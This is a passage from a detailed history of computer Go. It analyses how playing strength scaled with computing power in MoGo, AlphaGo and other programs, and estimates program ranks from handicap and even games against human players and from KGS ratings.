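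Most of the games in the study were between versions of the same two programs, and Coulom suspected that this exaggerated the gains. Dailey checked this by playing MoGo only against GNU Go, with up to 500 games at each level. McIntyre (2008) forwarded the results to GNU Go's developers in *Is Rémi correct?*. The table combines them with ratings for higher levels that topazg later quoted on a Go forum, in *Computer are strong?!*. Each row is three doublings above the one before, and the gains are averages over those three.

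| MoGo's level | Rating in full study | Gain per doubling | Rating against GNU Go only | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 688 | | 1004 | |
| 4 | 1554 | 289 | 1711 | 236 |
| 7 | 2058 | 168 | 2016 | 102 |
| 10 | 2470 | 137 | 2319 | 101 |
| 13 | 2757 | 96 | | |
| 16 | 2959 | 67 | | |

The first doublings in playouts added the most strength because a search with very few playouts chooses many bad moves. From level 10 to level 16, as playouts per move rose from about 65,000 to about 4.2 million, each doubling added an average of 82 points.

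Coulom's suspicion was right. Between levels 4 and 10, MoGo gained 916 points in the full study but only 608 against GNU Go, a third less. The real difference may be larger, because Dailey set GNU Go to level 10 for this check and level 8 for the main study, and a further test suggested that level 8 was, oddly, stronger. The ratings at the top are also uncertain by 60 points or more, because MoGo won 95% of its games there and a few more losses would change its rating noticeably.

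The 9×9 results carried over fairly well to the full board. MoGo's developers found that it won half its games against GNU Go with a million playouts per game and 84% with eight million, a gain of 287 points over three doublings, or about 96 per doubling. In *Go questions*, Laskos asked how much a doubling of speed was worth. Coulom estimated about 100 points on the full board and 70 on 9×9 in games between programs, and probably less against people. He had sometimes measured a 100-point improvement in Crazy Stone against other programs and then seen almost no change in its results on KGS.

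topazg concluded from Dailey's figures that each doubling added about one stone over normal thinking times, but this treats 100 Elo points as a stone. At the KGS rate of 230 points for dan players, a doubling is worth only 0.43 of a rank. Another poster in the same discussion gave an example that supports the lower figure. Many Faces of Go was supposed to be 1 dan on an ordinary two-core computer, and it held 2 dan on KGS with a machine about six times as powerful. Six times the power is 2.6 doublings, so each was worth about 0.4 of a rank. This is one program, though, and the poster did not say whether the 1 dan was also a KGS rank.

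### Many processors instead of one fast one

In *PACHI*, Baudiš and Gailly (2012) ran a similar experiment on their own program, Pachi, and again found that each doubling of the number of playouts added less strength than the one before. They also tested Pachi on clusters of networked computers and found smaller gains than on a machine whose processors shared one fast memory.

Parallel search is less efficient than sequential search because MCTS uses the results of earlier playouts to choose the next one. If 64 threads, or parallel streams of work, start at the same moment, they have the same information and would all explore the same line. Programmers reduced this problem by temporarily recording a "virtual loss" for a line while one thread explores it, which steers the other threads elsewhere. On a cluster, the computers must also exchange results over the network, so each one often works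 from outdated totals.

Richard Segal studied these limits in Fuego. He first had the program play 1,000 full-board games on a single core against a copy of itself with twice the time, then repeated this for progressively longer games. The gain from each doubling kept shrinking. A curve fitted to the results levelled off far below perfect play, and possibly below Zen's existing strength. Segal then modelled an ideal machine with many cores and one shared memory. The search ran almost perfectly in parallel on at least 64 threads with virtual loss, but on only eight without it. With thousands of threads at tournament speeds, Fuego would come close to its own ceiling, so even perfectly efficient parallel search would have added little.

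Dailey did not believe in the ceiling, and argued that nobody had played thousands of games at a day per move to test it. Segal accepted that the data could not distinguish a true ceiling from extremely slow improvement. A move may look good for a million playouts before the search finds the reply that refutes it, and the program may then need millions more to bring the move's average down. In theory the program eventually finds the right move, but in practice such slow improvement looks the same as a ceiling.

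Some positions show why extra playouts can add so little. *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go* (Huang and Müller, 2013) tested ten leading programs on two kinds of position. In the first, a player has two groups that are both safe with correct play. If playouts save each group 70% of the time, both survive in only 49% of them, and the program rates a won position as about even. The second was seki, where opposing groups coexist because whichever side tries to capture first loses its own stones. A few of the best programs apparently handled most of these positions correctly in their playouts. The other programs would have had to correct the error through whole-board search, which Huang and Müller found to be difficult.

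### What 3,200 cores were worth to MoGo

MoGo ran on 3,200 cores in August 2008, when it beat the professional Kim with nine handicap stones. That is 800 times the power of a four-core desktop computer, or 9.6 doublings. At 100 Elo points per doubling, the extra power would add 960 points. A player with that advantage wins 99.6% of games and is about four dan ranks stronger, at 230 points per rank.

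The true gain must have been smaller than 960 points. Dailey's upper levels gained 82 points per doubling, which would reduce the total to about 790. Taking off a third for the difference between the full study and the games against GNU Go leaves about 525. By Coulom's rule of thumb, a gain measured against another Monte Carlo program is worth about half as much against a program like GNU Go, and perhaps less against people, which would reduce the 960 points to 480. Either way, the supercomputer added little more than two dan ranks, even before subtracting what MoGo lost by spreading its search over a network. This is a rough estimate, since Dailey used the small board, and in the full-board test MoGo gained nearly 100 points per doubling against GNU Go itself. But that test covered only three doublings, and its longest games gave MoGo about 24 minutes on a two-core computer.

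Two other results from the time suggest that large clusters gave disappointing returns. In May 2008 Olivier Teytaud of the MoGo team estimated that MoGo, running on 64 four-core machines with a fast network, was between 1 kyu and 1 dan on KGS (quoted in Wegner 2008, *Parallel algorithms*). At the 2009 Computer Olympiad, Zen beat MoGo using a single four-core machine against MoGo's 640 cores, a difference of 7.3 doublings, nominally worth 730 points. Zen's software may have been that much better, or the cluster may have added far less than 730 points, and a tournament game can't show which.

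Coulom did not expect hardware alone to close the gap to professionals. The best programs then needed about five handicap stones against professionals, which Coulom valued at more than 1,000 Elo points. Making Crazy Stone a million times faster would take 20 doublings, worth 2,000 points at a constant rate, but Coulom thought even this would not be enough. For that to be true, the average doubling must have been worth less than half its usual value in games against professionals. *A Dynamical Systems Approach for Static Evaluation in Go* (2011) similarly concludes that, without added Go knowledge, MCTS needed too much computing power for each gain in strength to reach professional level on large boards in the foreseeable future. It notes that programs were weaker relative to people on 13×13 than on 9×9, and weaker still on 19×19.

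### AlphaGo's scaling study

Silver and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on AlphaGo, with two seconds of thinking time per move. AlphaGo used ordinary processors (CPUs) for the search and its playouts, and graphics processors (GPUs) for its neural networks. The versions in the last four rows of the table ran on several machines.

| Search threads | CPUs | GPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 8 | 2203 |
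| 2 | 48 | 8 | 2393 |
| 4 | 48 | 8 | 2564 |
| 8 | 48 | 8 | 2665 |
| 16 | 48 | 8 | 2778 |
| 32 | 48 | 8 | 2867 |
| 40 | 48 | 8 | 2890 |
| 40 | 48 | 1 | 2181 |
| 40 | 48 | 2 | 2738 |
| 40 | 48 | 4 | 2850 |
| 12 | 428 | 64 | 2937 |
| 24 | 764 | 112 | 3079 |
| 40 | 1,202 | 176 | 3140 |
| 64 | 1,920 | 280 | 3168 |

The gain from doubling the threads or GPUs depended on which component was limiting the others. With eight GPUs, the first doubling of threads added 190 points and the fifth added 89. The gains from adding GPUs shrank much faster. With 40 threads, the second GPU added 557 points, the next two added 112 and the next four added 40. The second GPU probably helped so much because 40 threads had been waiting for a single GPU to evaluate all their positions. A version with 40 threads and one GPU was rated slightly below a version with one thread and eight GPUs.

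The largest cluster had 35 times as many GPUs and 40 times as many CPUs as the best single machine, a little over five doublings. Its rating was 278 points higher, or about 53 per doubling, roughly half the rate Coulom gave for earlier programs. From the weakest configuration to the strongest, the same software gained 987 points, about four dan ranks at the KGS rate. Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, used this range to argue that AlphaGo's lead over other programs was partly due to hardware.

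All these opponents were versions of AlphaGo, so the gains could be exaggerated in the same way as MoGo's. The individual results are also noisy. The two-GPU version won 41% of its games against the eight-GPU version. The 152-point gap in their ratings predicts 29%, which is within the margin of error for that result.

Diminishing returns set in at different points for different programs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo, a later program built on neural networks, was 1,437 points stronger with 512 playouts a move than with 8, or about 240 points per doubling. The gain per doubling stayed roughly constant across networks of different strengths. These games were also between versions of one program, and the searches were much smaller than MoGo's, but each playout began from a far better evaluation.

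### How much of the progress was hardware

Grace compared hardware and software progress in six fields, including chess, Go and the factoring of large numbers. Across the six fields, gains from better algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from better hardware, so hardware accounted for between half and two thirds of the total. For Go alone, Grace found that programs improved by about one stone a year over three decades, with hardware gains "consistent with accounting for around half" of that improvement. Grace called the study a collection of first glances, and could not readily find hardware records for the Ing matches, which provided much of the early evidence.

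*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared the strength of Go programs since 1990 with the computing power they used. It used 104 observations and worked out each program's rank from its human opponents and the handicaps, much as Wedd had done. The computing power used nearly doubled every year, faster than processors alone improved, because teams also bought or borrowed larger machines. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a 246-point rise in strength. Differences in computing power explained 49% of the variation in strength, compared with 88% in chess.

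Thompson and colleagues call these points Elo, but they come from the European scale, where 100 points make one rank. A tenfold increase in computing power therefore corresponded to a gain of 2.5 ranks, and a doubling to 0.74. That is nearly twice the 0.4 of a rank suggested by experiments with fixed programs, probably because newer programs had better software as well as larger computers, and a comparison across programs attributes the gains from both to computing power. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figure implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use the extra power. They still argue that computing power caused the gains, citing the large sums that teams spent on machines and experiments in which developers varied only the computing power. Both are good evidence that power helps, but for Go such experiments support the smaller figure.

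The 49% measures how well computing power predicts the differences between programs, not how much of the progress came from hardware. The predictions were typically off by about 395 rating points, or four ranks. When Thompson and colleagues used the logarithm of the rating instead, the figure rose to 63%.

Combining the sources gives a rough estimate of hardware's share of the progress. If computing power doubled every year and each doubling was worth 0.4 of a rank, hardware added 0.4 of a rank a year. That is 40% of Grace's figure of one stone a year for total progress, reasonably close to Grace's own estimate of half.

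More recent work has dealt mainly with how playing strength grows with computing power. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) draws on published results for historical chess and Go programs, and explains how a constant Elo gain per doubling of computing power affects the odds of winning. A gain of 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.78. ICLR Blogposts' *Understanding Methods for Scalable MCTS* describes the same pattern in MuZero, a later DeepMind program, but still treats parallel search as a hard problem because each step depends on the results of earlier ones.

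Hardware's average share of the gains over the whole period also hides the change in 2006. Before then, faster processors added little, so software must have produced most of the gains. Afterwards, each doubling of processor speed was worth perhaps 0.4 of a rank because MCTS could use the extra speed. The old hand-coded programs would have gained very little from the computers of 2012, and MCTS could not have run enough playouts for strong play on the computers of 1990. Much of the improvement therefore required both the new method and faster machines, so any split between hardware and software is partly arbitrary.

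## Matches against strong human players, 1985 to 2015

A game against a person of known rank shows directly where a program stands on the human scale. Before about 2012, strong players nearly always gave the programs handicap stones on the full board, because they would have won an even game easily.

### Reading a rank from a handicap game

Under Nick Wedd's conversion rules, a program that receives n stones from a player of rank R has an even chance of winning if its own rank is R − (n − ½). If the program wins, it is probably not much weaker than this break-even rank, and if it loses, it is probably not much stronger.

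Ranks are numbered with 1 dan as 1, 1 kyu as 0, 2 kyu as −1 and so on. Wedd treats an 8p as an amateur 8⅔ dan. If an 8p gives a program nine stones, the break-even rank is 8⅔ − 8½, or ⅙, slightly better than 1 kyu.

A single game gives only a rough estimate of a program's rank, so Wedd's graph allows a margin of one stone on either side. Even a program two stones below the break-even rank wins about 15% of its games at kyu level and 7% at dan level. Several games at the same handicap narrow the range. A program at the break-even rank loses three games in a row one time in eight, but a kyu-level program one stone stronger loses all three only about one time in 37.

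### The Ing prizes

The winner of the Ing Foundation's annual tournament, held from 1985 to 2000, could earn further prizes by beating strong young human players. The program usually had to win two games out of three. According to computer-go.info, the prize was 100,000 Taiwanese dollars with a handicap of 17 stones, 150,000 with 15, 200,000 with 13, 250,000 with 11 and 400,000 with nine. From eight stones down to two, the prizes were 550,000, 700,000, 850,000, 1 million, 2 million, 5 million and 10 million. Winning three of five games without komi would have earned 20 million, and winning four of seven even games 40 million, or more than a million US dollars. The foundation paid each prize only once, and the next challenger had to take fewer stones.

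The table lists the recorded challenges on the full board. Where the opponents' rank is unknown, the last column is based on an assumed rank of amateur 6 dan, Wedd's figure for an insei.

| Year | Program | Stones | Opponents | Program's wins | Break-even rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Goliath | 17 | a 16-year-old 6 dan | 0 of 1 | 11½ kyu |
| 1991 | Goliath | 17 | three young 5 dans | 3 of 3 | 12½ kyu |
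| 1991 | Goliath | 15 | three young 5 dans | 0 of 3 | 10½ kyu |
| 1993 | HandTalk | 15 | three 12-year-old 3 dans | 1 of 3 | 12½ kyu |
| 1994 | Go Intellect | 15 | three top youth players | 0 of 3 | 9½ kyu |
| 1995 | HandTalk | 15 | youth champions aged 9 and 10 | 2 of 3 | 9½ kyu |
| 1995 | HandTalk | 13 | youth champions aged 9 and 10 | 2 of 3 | 7½ kyu |
| 1996 | HandTalk | 11 | three young players | 0 of 3 | 5½ kyu |
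| 1997 | HandTalk | 11 | three inseis | 2 of 3 | 5½ kyu |
| 1998 | Many Faces of Go | 9 | three inseis | 0 of 3 | 3½ kyu |
| 1999 | Go4++ | 9 | three inseis | 0 of 3 | 3½ kyu |
| 2000 | Wulu | 9 | three inseis | 0 of 3 | 3½ kyu |

Goliath's games of 1991 come closest to a controlled test. Against young 5-dan players, the program won all three games when it received 17 handicap stones and lost all three when it received 15, which puts its strength between about 12½ and 10½ kyu.

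HandTalk's opponents varied from year to year. In 1995 they were a nine-year-old and two ten-year-olds who had only a few minutes to practise, according to David Fotland's report on computer-go.info. The first games lost power around move 100 and were restarted from the beginning, and HandTalk won two of them. In 1996 the opponents were "quite strong", according to Fotland's report for that year on the same site, and they won every game at 11 stones. HandTalk won the 11-stone prize in 1997.

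The 1997 win corresponds to about 5 to 6 kyu. That may be slightly generous, because Fotland describes the usual opponents on Smart Games as amateur 5 or 6 dans aged around 12. If the inseis of 1997 were only 5 dan, an even score would imply a rank of 6½ kyu. Over both years HandTalk won two of six games at 11 stones, which is 120 Elo points, or 0.8 of a rank, below an even score and would make it about 6.3 kyu. An account on computer-go.info of a later bet puts the strongest programs of 1997 at around 1 kyu, but the Ing games don't support a rank that high.

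No program ever won the nine-stone prize. In 1998, two 14-year-olds and a ten-year-old all beat Many Faces of Go "convincingly", according to the event report on computer-go.info. Three programs lost nine games in a row at this handicap. A 5½ kyu program would win about 15% of such games and so lose nine in a row about one time in five, while a 3½ kyu program would do so one time in 512. The upper bound on Wulu's strength may be lower still, because computer-go.info's *2000 Ing Computer Goe World Championships* describes the program's opponents as local dan-level youngsters.

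Accounts of the prizes also disagree about the handicaps. The Ing Foundation called 17 stones a "16-move" handicap because it counted the 17th stone as Black's first ordinary move. The announcement of the 1998 event, computer-go.info's *1998 Ing Computer Goe Cup* (1998), described a ten-stone challenge, but the results list nine stones. The scoring rules caused confusion in 1988, when Codan's author resigned the program's 17-stone game, apparently forgetting that Ing scoring gave Black 17 extra points for the handicap stones.

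For more than ten years after HandTalk's win in 1997, no program had a recorded result that implied a higher rank. Many Faces of Go beat a Korean insei in 2001 and a 13-year-old of about 6 dan in 2005, but it received a 15-stone handicap both times.

### Players who knew the programs' weaknesses

In July 1997, four months before HandTalk won with an 11-stone handicap, the professional Janice Kim beat it at an artificial intelligence conference after giving it 25 stones. Müller reports in *Computer Go Game Records* that she won by only a few points. By Wedd's rules, a 19 kyu would need 25 stones for an even game against a 1p.

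Martin Müller, a 6 dan amateur and author of the program Explorer, then gave Many Faces of Go a larger handicap, 29 stones, at the US Go Congress in Santa Fe in August 1998 and won by six points. Müller later recalled that other people had placed side bets on the game and that the choice of 29 had something to do with Kim's game. The break-even rank for that handicap is 23½ kyu, not far above a beginner. Three months later, Many Faces of Go won the Ing tournament.

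*Two Representative Computer Go Games* (Müller, 2001) describes how Müller beat a program despite giving it an enormous handicap. He first scattered stones around the board to look for weak points, and the program defended well. In the bottom left corner he used a complicated ko fight to save one group and then kept making trouble from there. By move 85 the program's own group in that corner had only one eye. The program spent too many moves on a failed rescue and on attacking stones in the centre. Later Müller cut off a second group, in the lower right, and killed it by exploiting a hidden dependency between two eyes that looked safe. Most of the program's moves were reasonable. In Müller's view, its main fault was fighting a stronger opponent on equal terms when it could have played slow, safe moves and kept part of its lead.

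Jean-loup Gailly's games are stranger. He was only a 5 kyu, about the same rank as HandTalk by its Ing results, so the two should have played even. Yet Gailly beat HandTalk while giving it 12, 13 and 14 stones, the last by 117 points, and in 1998 he won while giving it 17. He also beat Go++ while giving it 20 stones. (Wedd's introduction to his list of matches gives HandTalk as the opponent in the 20-stone game, but the list itself gives Go++.) A 17-stone handicap makes an even game between a 5 kyu and a 21½ kyu, which is 16 ranks below HandTalk's level against the inseis.

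Gailly had spent many games looking for HandTalk's weaknesses. A hand-coded program tends to make the same mistake in the same kind of position, so an opponent who finds the mistake can keep steering the game towards it. Wedd thinks someone who persistently plays one program can improve by nine stones or more against it. Some of the 16-rank difference must have other causes. Gailly used the commercial version of HandTalk, which may have been weaker than the tournament version, and nobody knows how many ranks a handicap of 17 or 29 stones is worth. Still, the Ing results come from games against strong children who had hardly played against the programs, and the programs would have ranked far lower against people who played them every week.

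The randomness of Monte Carlo programs made this kind of preparation harder, since a player could no longer count on a program repeating a particular blunder. But players could still learn during a match. At the Taiwan Open in February 2009, MoGo played short series against several professionals and strong amateurs. In every series where both sides won at least one game, the human lost the first game and won the rest.

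### Handicap games against professionals, 2008 to 2015

On 7 August 2008, MoGo beat Myungwan Kim, a professional 8 dan, by 1.5 points with a nine-stone handicap at the US Go Congress in Portland. Kim estimated its strength at "two or maybe three dan", according to the American Go E-Journal (2008), though he thought some of its moves looked like 5 dan. A player of only about 1 kyu would be expected to win half the time against a professional at that handicap. Once MoGo was ahead, it played safely, even when that meant sacrificing stones, so Kim gained nothing by trying to complicate the game. Many Faces of Go had done the opposite when it lost with a 29-stone handicap.

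The table gives the main handicap games against professionals from 2008 to 2015, including losses. A dash marks unlisted hardware.

| Date | Program | Hardware | Professional | Stones | Program's result | Break-even rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2008 | MoGo | 256 cores, partly 4 | Catalin Taranu 5p | 9 | lost | 2 kyu |
| Aug 2008 | MoGo | 3,200 cores | Myungwan Kim 8p | 9 | won by 1.5 | 1 kyu |
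| Sept 2008 | Crazy Stone | 8 cores | Kaori Aoba 4p | 8 | won | 1 kyu |
| Sept 2008 | MoGo | 800 cores | Myungwan Kim 8p | 7 | lost twice | 2.2 dan |
| Dec 2008 | Crazy Stone | 8 cores | Kaori Aoba 4p | 7 | won | 0.8 dan |
| Aug 2009 | Zen | 8 cores | O Meien 9p | 7 | lost | 2.5 dan |
| Nov 2009 | Zen | – | Kaori Aoba 4p | 6 | lost | 1.8 dan |
| Nov 2010 | Zen | PC cluster | Kaori Aoba 4p | 6 | won | 1.8 dan |
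| Aug 2011 | Zen | 26 cores | Kozo Hayashi 6p | 5 | won | 3.5 dan |
| Mar 2012 | Zen | 22 cores | Masaki Takemiya 9p | 5 | won by 11 | 4.5 dan |
| Mar 2012 | Zen | 22 cores | Masaki Takemiya 9p | 4 | won by 20 | 5.5 dan |
| June 2012 | Zen | – | Joanne Missingham 6p | 4 | lost | 4.5 dan |
| Mar 2013 | Crazy Stone | – | Yoshio Ishida 9p | 4 | won by 2.5 | 5.5 dan |
| Mar 2013 | Zen | – | Yoshio Ishida 9p | 4 | lost | 5.5 dan |
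| Mar 2014 | Crazy Stone | – | Norimoto Yoda 9p | 4 | won by 2.5 | 5.5 dan |
| Mar 2014 | Zen | – | Norimoto Yoda 9p | 4 | lost | 5.5 dan |
| Mar 2015 | DolBaram | – | Cho Chikun 9p | 4 | won | 5.5 dan |
| Mar 2015 | Crazy Stone | – | Cho Chikun 9p | 3 | lost | 6.5 dan |

Progress was fastest between 2008 and 2012, when the handicap programs received against 8-dan and 9-dan professionals fell from nine stones to four in under four years. Takemiya, a Japanese professional, lost by 20 points after giving a program four stones and said, "I had no idea that computer go had come this far", according to the British Go Association.

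From 2013 to 2015 the handicap hardly changed. The table's games from those years come from the Densei-sen, an annual event in which the top two programs of the UEC Cup each played a 9p. *Densei matches* gives the results and a time limit of 30 minutes each, then 30 seconds a move. Crazy Stone's two wins at four stones were close, and Zen resigned both its games. In 2015 the organisers tried three stones for the first time, and Crazy Stone resigned against Cho Chikun.

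By Wedd's rules, the wins at four stones against 9p opponents put the best programs at 5.5 dan or above, and the loss at three stones puts them at 6.5 dan or below. This range seems too narrow, because its upper end is based on one game and Wedd's margin of one stone on each side would widen it to between 4.5 and 7.5 dan.

### How far the 5.5 to 6.5 dan range can be trusted

The four-stone games that Zen, Crazy Stone and DolBaram played against professionals from 2012 to 2015 provide a check. Excluding games where the record does not match players to programs, the programs won five of eight against 9p opponents. That result is 89 Elo points, or 0.4 of a dan rank, above an even score, which gives an estimate of 5.9 dan, well within the range.

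The programs should have done better against lower-ranked professionals, but they won only three of nine games at four stones. They lost to Missingham, Taranu, Ping-Chiang Chou 6p (twice), Li-Chun Yu 1p and Lian Xiao 7p. By Wedd's rules these opponents averaged 7.7 dan, which gives an estimate of 3.7 dan for the programs. DolBaram's results alone show the same discrepancy. It beat Cho with four stones in March 2015, but in November it lost to Lian with four and five stones and won only with six. The break-even rank for the six-stone game is 2.8 dan.

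With so few games, a difference of two ranks could be partly luck. The more likely explanation is that professional ranks are a poor guide to current strength, because they do not fall with age. Takemiya, Ishida and Cho had won most of their major titles before 2000. If they were no longer playing at the level of a typical 9p, the lower bound of 5.5 dan is too high. Whatever the professionals' ranks, the programs won eight of the 17 games, so four stones was close to a fair handicap.

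Exhibition conditions probably also helped the programs. The British Go Association questions how seriously professionals took these matches. At the 2015 European Go Congress, Hajin Lee 3p gave the program AyaMC a five-stone handicap and lost while providing live commentary. Organisers also chose handicaps to make the games interesting, so wins and losses were fairly balanced, but programs played few games at the handicaps just above and below.

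The published results make the programs look stronger than they were. On the day of MoGo's win in Portland, Kim also played three blitz games against it, winning at nine and 11 stones and losing at 12. Those results would put MoGo at roughly 3 to 4 kyu in fast games, but Wedd's list has only MoGo's nine-stone win. Wedd could list only the games he heard about, and a program's first win at a new handicap was far more likely to attract attention than another loss. The American Go E-Journal also overstated the programs' progress at first, quoting David Doshay, who had suggested the match, as saying that they had improved nine stones in a year. Four days later it printed a correction (American Go E-Journal, 2008), in which Doshay put the gain at seven to nine stones over "the last few years".

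The lower bound rose by more than five ranks between MoGo in 2008 and Zen in 2012, even though MoGo used 3,200 cores and Zen only 22. Better software was the main cause, even with a generous allowance for the difference between processors. Hardware can still make comparisons within a single year less reliable. MoGo lost to Kim twice at seven stones with a quarter of the cores it had used to win at nine. From move 39 to move 73 of the first loss, it also made the elementary mistake of chasing a ladder that could not work.

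### John Tromp's bet

Games against amateurs without a handicap avoid the problem of converting professional ranks and handicaps. The best known of these games came from a bet. In 1997 the programmer Darren Cook asked people in computer Go when a program would reach 1 dan. John Tromp, a Dutch 1 kyu player, thought the answers were too optimistic and bet Cook $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011.

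Tromp and Cook settled the bet in London over the last four days of December 2010. The match was now best of seven, and each player had 90 minutes, then five minutes for every 20 moves. The original terms let Cook use any hardware he could bring to the playing site, but the two later agreed to limit its cost to about $5,000 and to let him connect to a remote computer from the third game. Cook could choose a different program for each game, but Zen, probably the strongest, was unavailable because its author had declined to take part. Tromp had meanwhile become a strong European 2 dan, rated 2231, so the match no longer tested whether a program had reached 1 dan.

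Cook ran Many Faces of Go on a laptop, and Tromp won 4–0. The British Go Association's *London Open 2010* reports that Tromp thought the games were closer than the score and declined to repeat the bet because he expected to lose within a couple of years.

Tromp played again in January 2012, this time against Zen on a computer with 12 fast cores. Zen won 3–1. Tromp started the games at eight in the evening in New York, which may have made him tired. In a forum thread, *Rerun of the Tromp-Taylor bet*, the news site Go Game Guru said that Zen had thrown away a big lead in the first game.

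Cook used a weaker program on a weaker machine in the first match, so the two matches do not measure one year's progress. The 3–1 score in the second corresponds to a lead of 191 Elo points, or about one rank at this level, which would make Zen roughly a European 3 dan. Several commenters on the blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) made the same estimate, although Zen held 5 dan on KGS at the time. Four games cannot rule out a higher rank, but a European 5 dan would have lost a game to Tromp in only about one match in ten. Two months after the second match, Zen beat Takemiya with a four-stone handicap.

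### Franz-Josef Dickhut against Crazy Stone and Zen

The German software company codecentric sponsored a harder test in 2014 and 2015. Franz-Josef Dickhut, a 6 dan and eleven-time German champion, played a best-of-five match each year against one of the two leading programs. They played even games on KGS, and each side had an hour plus extra time.

Rémi Coulom expected Crazy Stone to lose every game of its 2014 match against Dickhut. In an interview published before the match (codecentric, 2014), he called the program clearly weaker than Dickhut, though not by much. He planned to use a 20-core machine capable of 40,000 playouts a second, but had to run the program on a desktop computer instead. Crazy Stone won the first game by 1.5 points, and Dickhut won the next three (Althöfer and Snatzke, 2014).

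After the match, codecentric (2014) interviewed both sides. Dickhut had played carelessly in the first game and let Crazy Stone build a large sphere of influence early, which suits Monte Carlo programs. He played more cautiously after that. He knew that the programs were bad at ko fights and some life-and-death positions, and when two moves seemed equally good he chose the one more likely to cause trouble, but he did not play bad moves just to set traps. Coulom attributed two of Crazy Stone's three losses to large life-and-death errors in the playouts. In the last game, a network fault left a second copy of the program running and using processor time. Coulom thought this made no difference, because the program had misevaluated a large group and would have played badly "even with 1000 times more CPU power".

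Zen had better hardware in 2015, four networked PCs with 64 cores in total. Hideki Kato, who developed its cluster version, gave it a 25% chance or less of winning, because he considered it a middle 5 dan at this speed and at least 200 Elo points behind Dickhut (codecentric, 2015). A 200-point gap gives a 24% chance of winning a single game, but only about a 9% chance of winning a best-of-five match. Zen won the first game by 1.5 points (Bonobo, 2015, *codecentric go challenge 2015*) and Dickhut won the next three, the same result as in 2014. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in the same month, but DeepMind did not announce the result until 27 January 2016.

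Across the two matches the programs won two games of eight, which implies a rating 191 Elo points, or about 0.8 of a dan rank, below Dickhut's. His European rating was about 5½ dan, which would put the programs at about 4.7 dan on the European scale. This estimate is very uncertain. Programs exactly as strong as Dickhut would lose a best-of-five match by 3–1 or worse in five cases out of 16, and would do so in both matches about one time in ten.

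Other even games point to a similar level. In 2015 Zen beat the 6 dan Wen-Chih Chen 2–1 in Istanbul and lost a game to another 6 dan, Yung-Hao Hung. In 2014 it had beaten Yoshikuni Tanaka, whose rank Wedd estimates at 6 dan. Including Dickhut's matches, the programs won five of 13 even games against 6 dans. This gives an estimate of 5.6 dan if all four opponents deserved that rank. Zen's worst result was in Budapest, where it lost twice to Rita Pocsai, a 5 dan with a European rating of 2429. These results put the best programs around 5 dan, the threshold of strong amateur level. That is near the bottom of the range estimated from the handicap games against 9p opponents, or just below it.

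### Games on the 9×9 board

Programs beat professionals without a handicap on 9×9 boards long before they could on the full board. In Paris in March 2008, MoGo won one of three 9×9 games against Catalin Taranu 5p. Its developers described this in *Supercomputer beats Go pro* (2008) as the first 9×9 win by a program over a professional. MoGo won the only game in which its link to a 256-core machine worked. In August 2009, Fan Hui beat MoGo 2–1 in Toulouse, and Fuego drew a two-game match with Chun-Hsun Chou 9p.

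Programs then began to win often, but they did not overtake their human opponents. In the largest test, in June 2011, ten professionals ranked from 1p to 5p played 30 even games against MoGoTW, a later version of MoGo, on 64 cores and won 21. On a 7×7 board, MoGoTW won all 20 games. That month MyGoFriend also beat Kim Young Sam (8p) 2–0 in a show match, but Kim won both of the extra games they played afterward.

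On the 9×9 board, Zen lost all six games against three professionals in November 2012, running on a cluster of four PCs, and all four games against two others in February 2014. These results contradict a June 2014 magazine article, quoted by yebellz in *Go AI Before AlphaGo*, that put the top 9×9 programs "on a par with the best human players". Another poster in the same discussion calculated that one of Zen's losses would have been a draw with a komi of 7 instead of 6.5.

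In November 2014, O Meien 9p played one game against each of six programs running on ordinary laptops. He won four, lost to Nomitan and drew with Aya. He might have beaten Aya if he had not thought they were playing under Japanese rules.

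## Ratings on the KGS server, 2005 to 2016

On KGS, programs played ordinary members every day, and the server ranked both on one scale. This produced the first continuous record of how well Go programs did against people. Matches against strong players, by contrast, were occasional, and the organisers chose the opponents and the handicaps.

### Ranked accounts and monthly tournaments

According to KGS's *Bot FAQ*, a program could have a rank if an administrator approved it. Members could then play it in the server's Computer Go room or let the automatic pairing system find them a program. Some accounts played far more than any person could. Mef's *A Curious Case Study in KGS Ranks* describes an account running GNU Go that played about 17,000 rated games in six months. One day an operator error made it forfeit nearly all its games, and it won 6 and lost 236. Its rank fell by about a fifth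 of a stone and recovered in less than a week. Chance hardly affects a rank based on that many games, but the rank can still be wrong if the conditions favour the program in every game.

Tournaments for programs provide dated records of their ranks from 2005 onwards, because KGS listed each entrant's rank beside its name. Nick Wedd organised a trial on 9×9 boards in March 2005, described in *Test KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2005), and the *First KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2005) followed on the full board in April. GNU Go won both. According to computer-go.info, the 111th tournament took place in April 2015, an average of nearly one a month for ten years. An account's rank was based on all its rated games, which were mostly against people.

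Tournament placings are a poorer guide to strength than ratings. In the *Third KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2005), Go++ was more than 150 points ahead in one game when it stopped moving and lost on time. At the *Forty-sixth KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2009), Zen had the highest KGS rank of the entrants, but a version of MoGo on a two-core computer beat it twice and won the event. According to *Computer Go Tournaments on KGS*, Zen won every annual championship from 2011 to 2017. The championship added up points from all the year's tournaments, but Aya, Fuego, Pachi and Crazy Stone all won individual tournaments in 2014 and 2015.

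Sensei's Library, a wiki about Go, kept a list of the dates on which programs reached each rank. It counted a rank only if the program had held it for at least 20 rated games in a row. This excluded accounts that held a new rank only briefly, but it was not a strict test, because a program playing at 15 seconds a move could finish 20 games in a day. The random error in a win rate over 20 games is also about 11 percentage points, or a third of a dan rank.

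### Zen's rise from 1 dan to 7 dan

Zen was the first program to reach each dan rank on KGS from 1 to 7, with the possible exception of 5 dan. Its author, the Japanese programmer Yoji Ojima, at first used the pseudonym Yamato. Zen played under several accounts. Zen19 was the original, and Hideki Kato ran Zen19D, the version distributed over several computers. Zen19S and Zen19N played slower games, and Zen19X appeared in 2016.

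| Date | Rank | Account | Time limit | Cores | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| spring 2009 | 1 dan | Zen19 | – | 4 | soon after its first game on 26 March |
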